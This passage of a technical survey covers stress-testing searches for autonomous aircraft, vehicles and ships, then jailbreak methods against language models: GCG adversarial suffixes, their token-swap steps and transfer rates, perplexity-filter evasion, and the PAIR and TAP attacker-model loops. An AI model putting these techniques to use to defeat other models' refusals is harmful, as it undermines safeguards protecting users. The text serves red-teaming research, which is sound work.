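where |X(s)| is the number of disturbances already tried there. In their aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85. After 2,000 runs, this allows about 320 different first disturbances, with an average of six runs each. Double progressive widening places a similar limit on the number of next states recorded for each disturbance, |S′(s, x)| < k′N(s, x)^α′. It is useful when the same disturbance can lead to different next states. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) credits it with better performance when the choice of actions is large or continuous.

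With these settings, random rollouts decide much of each run. If the search spread its 2,000 runs evenly over the branches, the tree would reach only about three or four steps into a fifty-step run. The selection rule instead concentrates runs on promising branches, so the tree grows deeper there. The search therefore exploits sequence more when some beginnings quickly stand out from others.

### Random seeds in place of disturbances

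Lee and colleagues applied tree search to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They had the system only as a compiled program and could not read, save or restore its internal state, so they searched over the seeds of the simulator's random number generator.

A seed is a set of integers that fixes what the generator produces next. At each step, the search passes a seed to the simulator, which draws a disturbance from p(x | s). The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same run, so the search can use the sequence in place of the hidden state. Each seed leads to exactly one next state, so the search doesn't need the second half of double progressive widening.

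Like token numbers, the seeds have no useful distance between them. Seed 4,000 may produce level flight and seed 4,001 a steep turn. Because the search chooses only seeds, it cannot infer that a slightly steeper turn would bring two aircraft closer together. It can learn only that runs with the same beginning tend to have similar endings. This version of adaptive stress testing therefore exploits the sequential structure of the runs but not the smooth motion of the simulated aircraft.

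Hidden state adds computation because the search can't resume from a saved point. Every run has to start from the beginning and replay its seeds. A search of 2,000 runs with up to 50 steps each takes up to 100,000 simulator steps for one encounter.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

The failure in the aircraft study was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X's vertical commands, after a delay of five seconds for the first command and three for later ones.

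Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate, which added no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem. When a search found no near collision, the testers could not tell whether it had missed one or whether the starting positions made one impossible.

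They also compared tree search with random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as the time limit increased, and random sampling found none at any limit they tried.

This is good evidence that sequence helps. Uniformly chosen seeds produce disturbances from the same distribution that the random baseline uses, so tree search's advantage did not come from sampling a more dangerous distribution. The measured time also includes the time tree search spends maintaining its tree. The comparison does not include CMA-ES or Bayesian optimization, so a numerical optimizer with access to the disturbance values might have done as well.

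Seeds also made it easy to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran one simulator with ACAS X and another with its predecessor, TCAS, on the same seeds, and rewarded runs in which only one of them failed. For each system, they searched 2,700 encounters for runs in which it alone failed, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. They found 28 such failures for ACAS X, from 10 encounters, and 39 for TCAS, from 22 encounters.

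### A neural network that outputs a Gaussian

For road vehicles, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. The policy is a neural network that receives the state and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over disturbances. Training sets the spread separately, and it is the same for every state. At each step, the search draws a disturbance from this distribution and passes it to the simulator.

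After each batch of runs, training makes disturbances more probable if they led to better results than expected. For a single disturbance x, drawn with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the update pushes the mean in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where A, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than the average from that state. If a pedestrian accelerates more than the mean and the run goes better than expected for the search, the mean acceleration rises in similar situations. Trust region policy optimisation, the training method in this study, limits how far each update can change the distribution.

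The network needs to handle only one step at a time. A run of 100 steps with six disturbances per step contains 600 numbers, but the policy outputs only six means at each step, given the state. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses the same simplification, replacing a distribution over whole runs with a Gaussian for each step that depends on the current state.

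Unlike the seed search, the policy also relies on smoothness. Moving the mean towards a successful disturbance makes nearby disturbances more likely too, and a network usually gives similar outputs for similar states. If the policy outperforms tree search, working step by step can't be the only reason, because both methods do that.

### The crosswalk study

Koren and colleagues compared the two methods on a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The vehicle used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic at a safe distance. It treated the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle to follow and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

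The search controlled six numbers per pedestrian at every step: two components of acceleration and four errors in the vehicle's measurements of position and velocity. Each test began with a single pedestrian 2 metres from the centre of the nearer lane, a single pedestrian 4 metres from it, or one pedestrian at 2 metres and a second on the other side of the road, walking towards the first.

The reward was 0 for a collision. If a run reached its time limit without one, the reward was −10,000, minus another 1,000 for every metre between the vehicle and the closest pedestrian. At all other steps it was −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbances are from their expected values in standard deviations. This term replaced the log probability in the original reward.

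Koren and colleagues counted calls to the simulator's step function. They report that deep learning needed "less than 1%" of the steps that tree search needed. However, they obtained the tree-search figures by averaging 100 single runs of the search and multiplying by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. They did not do this for deep learning. The table includes the tree-search figures without the multiplication:

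| Starting arrangement | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, one run | Deep learning | Deep learning relative to reported figure | Deep learning relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 4.91 × 10⁸ | 4.91 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁵ | 0.16% | 16% |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 × 10⁶ | 1.85 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁵ | 43% | 43 times as many |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 × 10⁹ | 1.61 × 10⁷ | 10⁶ | 0.06% | 6% |

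Even on the reported figures, the claim fails for the pedestrian at 4 metres, where deep learning used 43% as many steps as tree search. Without the multiplication, the claim fails in every scenario. Deep learning then has an advantage of about 6 times with the pedestrian at 2 metres and 16 times with two pedestrians, while tree search has an advantage of 43 times with the pedestrian at 4 metres.

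The single-run comparison is biased in the other direction. The tree-search figures count steps to the first collision, while the deep learning figures count steps until the policy converged on a solution. The policy may have caused its first collision much earlier. At 4,000 steps per batch, 8 × 10⁵ steps is 200 batches, and some of them probably went into making an existing collision more likely. The published numbers therefore don't give a reliable ratio for finding either a first collision or a likely one.

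The pedestrian at 4 metres was also an easy case. Koren and colleagues explain that walking on at the expected pace from there should lead to a collision, so little search was needed to find one. A random baseline would have shown how easy the case was, but the study compares only tree search and deep learning.

Deep learning found likelier collisions than tree search, with rewards of −62, −1.7 and −52 in the order of the table, compared with −131, −38 and −161. Much of the gap came from sensor noise. Six random disturbances together typically lie about 2.4 standard deviations from their expected values, which lowers the reward by about 1.2 per step, or 120 over a hundred steps. The deep-learning policy can learn to output noise close to zero, but tree search uses seeds, which always produce random draws. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search rewards as if the noise had been zero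 and got −71, −15 and −104. This removes 87% of the gap for the pedestrian at 2 metres and about half of it for two pedestrians.

With two pedestrians, a single seed determined the disturbances for both. This also handicapped tree search, which could not keep a good move for one pedestrian while improving the other's.

The deep learning policy also received the relative positions and velocities of the vehicle and the pedestrians, while tree search had only its own history of seeds. Because tree search lacked both this state information and numerical control, the study can't show how much each contributed. The policy was also less general than the step counts suggest. *Efficient Autonomy Validation* points out that this early version needed a separate training run for each starting position.

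### Reward only at the end of a run

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a trajectory predictor from a commercial flight management system then in development. The predictor takes a complete flight plan and calculates the path the aircraft will fly, so it does not react at every step as the systems in the aircraft and crosswalk studies did. A failure was a turn whose reported length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its radius and angle.

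Moss and colleagues kept the tree but changed the order of events. The search builds a plan one waypoint at a time, up to twelve, and runs the predictor only when the plan is complete. Running it on every partial plan would have been too expensive. All the reward arrives at that point:

$$R=\begin{cases}(\log p-d)\,R_E & \text{if the plan causes a failure}\\ \log p-d & \text{if it does not}\\ 0 & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

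They set R_E to 100 and defined d to be negative for a failure, and more negative for a larger error. Backup then passes the final reward to the earlier waypoints, so the average at each branch still shows which beginnings have led to good results.

The change is smaller than it appears, because the original method also provided the miss distance only at the end, and its intermediate rewards measured only likelihood. However, the search can no longer stop a run early, because the predictor has to process the whole plan every time. Testing a language model with a prompt has the same structure, since a search can write the prompt one token at a time but the model responds only after the last token.

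Multiplying by R_E has a drawback, because it can make a small failure score lower than a harmless plan. If log p is −200, a failure with d = −100 (an error of about 27 feet) scores −10,000, while a harmless plan with d = 400 scores −600. With this log p, the reward favours a failure only when d is below −200, an error of more than about 74 feet. Most failures in the study were much larger than this, so the search still worked. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may not suit other applications.

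Each method ran for 5,000 trials. Tree search produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method 24 and random sampling 5. Random routes from an existing navigation database produced none.

Tree search and random sampling differed much more in how many failures they found than in how soon they found the first. Tree search found its first failure on trial 61, and random sampling on trial 128. At its failure rate of 5 in 5,000, random sampling would have about a 6% chance of finding a failure within 61 trials, so a single early success is only weak evidence that tree search is faster. After about 500 trials, tree search began to repeat what had already worked. Many of its failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues say that some cases may differ only slightly.

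The search encouraged this repetition because, halfway through each rollout, it inserted the best action it had found so far. In this simulator, the same seed always gives the same distance and direction from the previous waypoint, so a seed that places a waypoint almost on top of the previous one can cause a failure almost anywhere in the plan. The search may have gained less from long sequences than from finding one bad pair of waypoints and reusing it.

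### Recent tests on ships and trucks

Adaptive stress testing can also handle hidden state by giving the policy a memory. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a ship's collision avoidance system whose internal state the search cannot read. Their policy uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from one decision to the next.

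They also shorten the sequence. The policy controls two other ships and gives each one a new waypoint only when that ship reaches the previous one. With five waypoints per ship, a run contains at most ten decisions. Between waypoints, the reward encourages headings that would intercept the ship under test. Unlike the original reward, this gives the search an early sign of whether a run is going well. The testers based it on their knowledge of geometry, so any benefit comes partly from that knowledge.

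Sitorus and colleagues trained each type of policy five times, for 10 million decisions each time. The policies with memory caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations, compared with 65.2% for the same algorithm without memory and 51.8% for soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The 1.6-point difference is too small to show that memory helps, because scores without memory ranged from 58% to 71% between training runs. The difference was 10 points in the first pair of runs, so comparing only those two runs would have been misleading. Training took an average of five to seven days on 64 processor cores.

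*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to the planner of a commercial automated truck. In a highway scenario where another vehicle cuts in, the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. After 1,000 training runs, a soft actor-critic policy caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs. The same policy caused a collision in every run when the cut-in was moved 5 metres closer or farther away.

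Those 1,000 runs do not include the 4,500 that Warner and colleagues used to choose the training settings, with 300 runs for each of 15 configurations. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of the runs failed, compared with only 3% at 0.001 or 0.00005.

The policy could also use much larger errors than random sampling would normally produce, because the reward penalised unlikely errors but did not forbid them. Its collisions had an average log probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for those found by the study's other method, a diffusion model. Some of the policy's success therefore came from changing the sampling distribution. A random search with larger errors would have shown how much, but the study did not include one. The seed-based aircraft search did not have this problem, because every disturbance came from the original distribution.

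The policy's collisions also resembled one another. Delecki and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing, which tend to converge on a single failure. The diffusion model produced more varied collisions, but caused them in only about 3% of its 300 test runs. It generates the errors for a complete run at once instead of choosing disturbances step by step, then trains again on the 30% of runs that come closest to a collision. It still found collisions that 2,000 random runs had missed, so a search can find rare failures in this planner without choosing each disturbance in turn.

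## Gradients: guided token search in language models

The driving searches all treat the vehicle as a closed box, running it and observing what happens. With white-box access to a language model, a search can also use gradients. A twenty-token prompt has roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and measuring the loss after each would take one forward pass per swap. A single backward pass can estimate the loss for all of them. The estimates are poor, but a search can use them to choose a few hundred swaps to test.

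### From HotFlip to GCG

The estimate goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. The loss has no gradient with respect to a letter, because nothing lies between "a" and "b". But the classifier receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that letter's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else, and the loss has a gradient with respect to the entries of that list.

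The same works for tokens. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. Multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding as the lookup, and unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. If a is the current token, b its replacement, and E_a and E_b their embeddings, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

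$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (E_b - E_a)^\top\, \nabla_{E_a} L$$

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current embedding. The estimated change in loss is this slope multiplied by the displacement to the new embedding, which assumes that the slope stays constant between the two.

HotFlip ranks every possible flip of a letter by the estimate alone, using one forward and one backward pass. It then runs a beam search, which extends the ten most promising sequences of flips and drops the rest. On average, the search changed 4.18% of an article's letters to make the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.5. Testers still rank changes this way. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the method defensively, to choose token swaps in a model's written reasoning that make the text less useful for training an unauthorised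 copy.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts that draw out what a fill-in-the-blank model has already learned, such as facts or how to judge the sentiment of a film review. The search picks one position, uses the gradient estimate to shortlist between 10 and 100 replacement tokens, and adds a check by running a forward pass on each to measure its true effect. In a test of factual knowledge, the model ranked the right answer first 43.3% of the time with the resulting prompts, compared with 34.1% with the best earlier prompts.

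*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a suffix, a run of tokens after the user's request, that makes the target model begin its response by agreeing to a request it would normally refuse. The objective is the token-forcing loss for that opening. Like AutoPrompt, GCG uses gradients to estimate which token swaps will lower the loss, then checks candidate swaps by computing their actual loss. It differs mainly in considering swaps at every position of the suffix in each step, instead of choosing one position beforehand.

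### One step of the search

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used in their comparisons, one step of GCG on a twenty-token suffix goes as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current prompt to get the gradient at each of the twenty positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidates, each time picking a position at random and then a token at random from its shortlist.
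4. Run a forward pass on each candidate to measure its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest true loss and start again from there.

Each step therefore tests about one in 1,250 of the possible swaps. A full run of 500 steps takes 256,500 forward passes and 500 backward passes, while testing every swap at every step would take 320 million forward passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 120 tokens of prompt and target phrase, the full run comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Nearly all of these go into checking candidates, and the backward passes that compute the gradients used to select them make up less than half a percent.

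A run tests only 256,000 of the 10^90 possible suffixes. It can succeed because each step starts from the previous step's best candidate, and 500 swaps are enough to change each of the twenty positions 25 times on average.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt at the same number of candidates per step. The hardest task was to make the target model produce an exact string, averaging 16 tokens in length. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. Two methods based on continuous relaxation produced none of the strings.

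GCG and AutoPrompt use the same first-order estimate, so the gap between them shows the benefit of spreading candidates over all positions, not the benefit of gradients. If AutoPrompt picks a position where no swap helps much, it uses all 512 forward passes there. GCG tests about 26 swaps at each position and can choose the swap with the largest gain.

GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests, by summing their gradients and losses. Each candidate then needs a forward pass for every request included so far, but the tester can reuse the resulting suffix on new requests. A suffix optimised on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

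### Why the estimate is poor

A slope describes the loss close to the current embedding, but a swap jumps straight to another token's embedding, which may be far away. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3. The prompt has one position, and the loss for an embedding u is

$$L(u) = 2 + (u-1)^2$$

The prompt currently contains A, where the slope is −2. The first-order estimate gives these losses:

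| Token | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 6 |

C has the lowest estimated loss, −3, which is impossible because the negative log of a probability can't be negative. C actually raises the loss from 3 to 6, cutting the probability of the target phrase from 5% to 0.25%. B would have raised that probability to 13.5%. The estimate's error equals the square of the jump's length, so it is 1 for B and 9 for C. The straight-line estimate is least reliable for long jumps in the downhill direction, where it predicts the largest gains.

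A search that always took the gradient's top-ranked candidate would alternate between C and A forever, because at C the slope is 4 and the estimate ranks A above B. With a shortlist of two, the search measures the true loss of both B and C at the first step and chooses B.

Embeddings in a real model have thousands of dimensions, but the difficulty is the same. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a search for tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes the errors in the estimate to tokens far from the current one and describes the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as a way to compensate for them. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw that a small change to a word can have a large effect inside their classifier. When they changed one letter to turn "local" into "loral", the classifier's representation of the misspelled word was closest to that of "moral".

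How good does the shortlist have to be? If a share q of the shortlisted swaps would lower the loss, a batch of 512 contains at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{512}$$

This probability is 40% when q is 0.1% and 99.4% when q is 1%. Suppose one swap in a thousand would help. A gradient that raises the share to one in a hundred in the shortlist would make a step almost certain to find an improvement, even though about 99% of the shortlisted swaps would not help. If one swap in a hundred helps without the gradient, random candidates would almost always include an improvement, though perhaps a smaller one. The gradient is most useful when good swaps are rare but the shortlist still includes some of them.

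The gradient affects the search only by determining which tokens are shortlisted. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a search over prompts with a vocabulary of two tokens. Any shortlist of two or more would contain the whole vocabulary, and the gradient's ranking would have no effect, so the experiment had to use a shortlist of one. With 32,000 tokens, a shortlist of 256 leaves out more than 99% of the vocabulary, so the ranking does affect which candidates the search can test, but it may not select better ones. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that on one defended model, GCG did not significantly outperform an unguided greedy search with the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates.

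### Predicting the gradient

If a rough ranking is enough, the tester may not need to compute the gradient. *White-to-Black* (2019) was an early example of this approach and trained a separate model on examples of HotFlip's choices. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace only the backward pass in GCG.

Their predictor is a linear regression that takes the target model's internal state at layer 18, which the forward pass produces anyway, and predicts the direction of the gradient at each position. For HarmBench, one of their two benchmarks, they fitted it to 16,640 examples. These came from suffixes produced in GCG runs on 80 requests and from copies of those suffixes with one random token changed. The search shortlists 64 tokens per position, measures the true loss of the candidates as usual, and runs for 25 steps.

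| Target model | Benchmark | Success with computed gradient | Success with predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The differences are all within measurement uncertainty. The version with predicted gradients processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second where the attack worked at all.

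This speed-up is larger than expected from the operation count, since removing the backward pass would save only about 0.4% of the arithmetic with 512 candidates per step. Ciosek and colleagues say only that they used the GCG software's default batch size, and they measure elapsed time, which also depends on how efficiently the software runs each pass. A tester with a large batch and a different implementation might gain much less.

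The success rates suggest that GCG can work with an approximate gradient because it checks every candidate against the true loss before accepting it. Ciosek and colleagues also tested attacks without that check, which alter the embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens. In these attacks the gradient alone determines the change to the input, so any error in the gradient directly affects the result. On Qwen3-4B, predicted gradients produced 532% more successes per second, but the share of successful attacks fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

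A more accurate gradient did not always make the attack more successful. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, one predictor predicted the correct sign for 61.0% of the gradient's entries and another for 59.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The attack succeeded on 12.6% of requests with the first predictor, 20.7% with the second and 6.1% with the exact gradient. However, Ciosek and colleagues had chosen the attack settings to suit predicted gradients, which may have put the exact one at a disadvantage.

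The token-level results don't show that GCG needs a gradient. Ciosek and colleagues' baseline, which used suffixes of random tokens without any search, succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-3B. This baseline omits both the gradient and the check on the true loss, so it can't separate their effects. The results don't include a search that draws its candidates at random and then keeps the best one, as GCG does. The runs were also short, at 25 steps instead of 500. The quality of the shortlist of candidates probably matters more late in a long run, when helpful swaps are rarer.

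### Getting stuck

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can reach a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though changing two tokens together would. A twenty-token suffix has about 195 billion possible two-token changes, far too many to test, and the first-order estimate ignores how two swaps interact because it only adds their separate effects.

The starting point affects where the search ends up. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG to look for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. GCG's success depended strongly on the initial prompt, and parallel searches often ended with very different losses. The paper's own method first builds several starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps the descendants of each starting prompt in a separate group, so that one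 early success can't crowd out the others, and it alternates between gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. This method consistently outperformed GCG, but the comparison measured feature activation, not token-forcing loss.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried simulated annealing, in which a search sometimes accepts a worse result in order to escape a local optimum. Their version draws the shortlist at random, favouring tokens with better gradients, and then keeps a candidate with probability proportional to

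$$\exp(-\Delta L / T)$$

where ΔL is how much worse the candidate is than the best in its batch, and T is a temperature that controls how often the search accepts a worse one. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate for ordinary GCG had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the gain could be chance. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the two methods did about equally well. Doubling the scale of the temperature made the results worse.

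Ordinary GCG already has some randomness, although Tan and colleagues describe it as fully deterministic. It samples candidates from the shortlist and accepts the best of the batch even when that candidate is worse than the current prompt. This may be one reason adding more randomness helped so little.

### Access to the model

A tester with only black-box access can't compute gradients, and has to search on an open model and hope that the prompts transfer.

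Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open models of about 7 billion parameters, with 100 requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Even with white-box access, the success rate ranged from 11% on DeepSeek's model to 94% on Mistral's. When they tried the prompts found on one model on the other four, success ranged from 0% to 73%. The highest rate was for prompts found on Llama-2 and tried on Vicuna, where an attack counted as a success if the optimised tokens worked either before or after the request. The rate was 24% with the tokens only in their original place after the request. None of the prompts found on Vicuna worked on Llama-2.

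Zou and colleagues had earlier reported that suffixes optimised on open models transferred to commercial models of 2023. They counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, and by this measure they broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 but 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggest that transfer to the GPT models was higher because one of their open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, gradients help a tester without access to the target model's weights mainly when a similar open model exists.

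### When the loss falls without a failure

The choice of target phrase matters because a response can open with that phrase and still be harmless. Zou and colleagues point out that if the target is a single word of agreement, the search can reach it with a suffix that cancels the original request and replaces it with a harmless one. They therefore use a longer phrase that restates the request.

As the search lowers the loss, its suffixes can become less effective on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix against four open models at once and tracked how often the current version also worked on other models. This transfer rate rose during the first half of the 500 steps and fell during the second, while the loss on the four models kept declining slowly. The search had apparently begun to exploit quirks of those four models. Stopping earlier would have produced a more transferable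 suffix, but the loss did not indicate when to stop.

Tan and colleagues measured how much GCG's success rate depends on the judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, GCG succeeded on 93.3% of requests when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the responses. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the study, GPT-4o judged only 4.0% of responses harmful. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to GCG because their losses are harder to optimise. The experiment can't establish this, since the three models came from different developers and differed in training as well as size. The search also tested only 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, about 8% of the total number that Zou and colleagues tested in a full run.

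## Prior knowledge: attacker models that rewrite prompts

GCG searches among roughly 10^90 possible twenty-token suffixes, nearly all of them gibberish that a person trying to make a chatbot fail would never type. The argument for using prior knowledge is that the best search proposes only inputs worth trying, so it avoids the trials that other methods need to find those inputs.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, even without feedback. In the made-up cut-in example, 2.7% of the possible scenarios end in a collision, so random sampling needs about 38 trials on average to find one. A tester who knows only that short gaps and high closing speeds are dangerous can sample from the shortest quarter of the gaps and the highest quarter of the speeds. In that range, 42% of cut-ins end in a collision, so the average falls to 2.4 trials.

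Nobody can write an equally simple rule for prompts, but a language model can serve the same purpose. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and writes by sampling from these probabilities. If about 20 tokens are plausible at each step, the number of twenty-token prompts drops from 10^90 to 20^20, or about 10^26. That is still far too many to try, so fluency can't be the whole explanation. The model's training text also includes people arguing, persuading and telling stories. An instruction that states the test goal steers the writing towards the small share of fluent text relevant to that goal.

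### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a loop called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer on whether it contains the harmful content named in the test goal. This score is the objective. The attacker model then uses a record of the prompts, answers and scores to write its next prompt and a short assessment of what to improve. The target model receives only the current prompt, not the record, and the tester needs only black-box access to it.

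For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate records for up to three rounds each, so each search used at most 90 queries. They used Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model and Llama Guard, an open model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, as the judge. The last column of the table shows their results recalculated with every failed search counted as 90 queries.

| Target model | Attack success rate (100 goals) | Queries per success, successful searches only | Queries per success, all searches |
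|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The "twenty queries" in the title refers only to successful searches. For the most resistant targets, an average over successful searches is nearly meaningless. By that average, Claude Instant appears to take fewer queries to break than GPT-4, but when unsuccessful searches are included, finding one failure took about 24 times as many. GCG succeeded on 56% of the same goals with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2, using about 256,000 trials per goal. All these target models are now outdated, and the rates can't be applied to current ones.

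Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a record, with diminishing returns after that. Part of this pattern arises because searches stop once they succeed, so fewer reach later rounds. But beyond 50 rounds the success rate fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Their choice of many fresh starts and few revisions makes PAIR close to random sampling from a very good distribution. This suggests that PAIR's success comes more from the attacker model's prior knowledge than from learning from the target's answers.

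### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every prompt that the search has kept. Before any variants are sent to the target, a judge model deletes those that no longer ask for the same thing, because a helpful answer to a harmless request is not a failure. The target answers the rest, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, each with its own record of earlier attempts.

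The maximum number of queries follows from the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d. Round one has a single starting point, and each later round starts from as many prompts as the tree has produced, up to w:

$$\text{queries} \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b\,\min(b^i, w)$$

With b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, the first round can send 4 prompts, the second 16, and each of the other eight 40, for a total of 340. Mehrotra and colleagues give the simpler bound w × b × d = 400. Actual searches sent far fewer prompts. On Llama-2-7B, 96% of searches failed, but the average across all searches was only 66.4 prompts, so the failed ones averaged at most about 69. Deleting off-topic prompts must have removed most of the possible tree.

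Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge for both. With GPT-4 as the target, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests using 28.8 queries on average, and PAIR succeeded on 60% using 39.6. With GPT-4o as the target, TAP succeeded on 94% using 16.2 queries, and PAIR on 78% using 40.3. These averages include failed searches, so dividing them by the success rate gives the number of queries per failure found. For GPT-4, this is 32 with TAP and 66 with PAIR. For Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP also used about twice as many queries per request, so its advantage in queries per failure found is much smaller, at 194 against 229.

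They then removed one component at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Keeps off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Writes one variant instead of four, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching clearly helped, since a drop from 84% to 48% on 50 requests is too large to be chance. The drop to 72% is only six requests and could be chance, although off-topic prompts could plausibly have caused it by filling all ten places and pushing out the useful ones. The evidence for the saving in queries is stronger.

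### A rewrite and a token swap

An attacker model can change fifty tokens at once and keep them consistent with one another, so it can escape local optima where GCG, which changes one token per step, gets stuck.

Token swaps also nearly always produced text that wasn't fluent, while rewrites nearly always kept it fluent. Chao and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt against a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. On Vicuna, the filter cut the success rate of GCG, which swaps tokens, from 56% to 3%, and that of PAIR, which rewrites prompts, from 88% to 81%.

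Rewriting is much less precise in other respects. GCG can detect that a swap has raised the probability of the target phrase from 1% to 1.1% and build on it. A judge that reads two refusals will usually give both the same score, so an attacker model has no measure of small progress and has to rely on the text of the answer instead.

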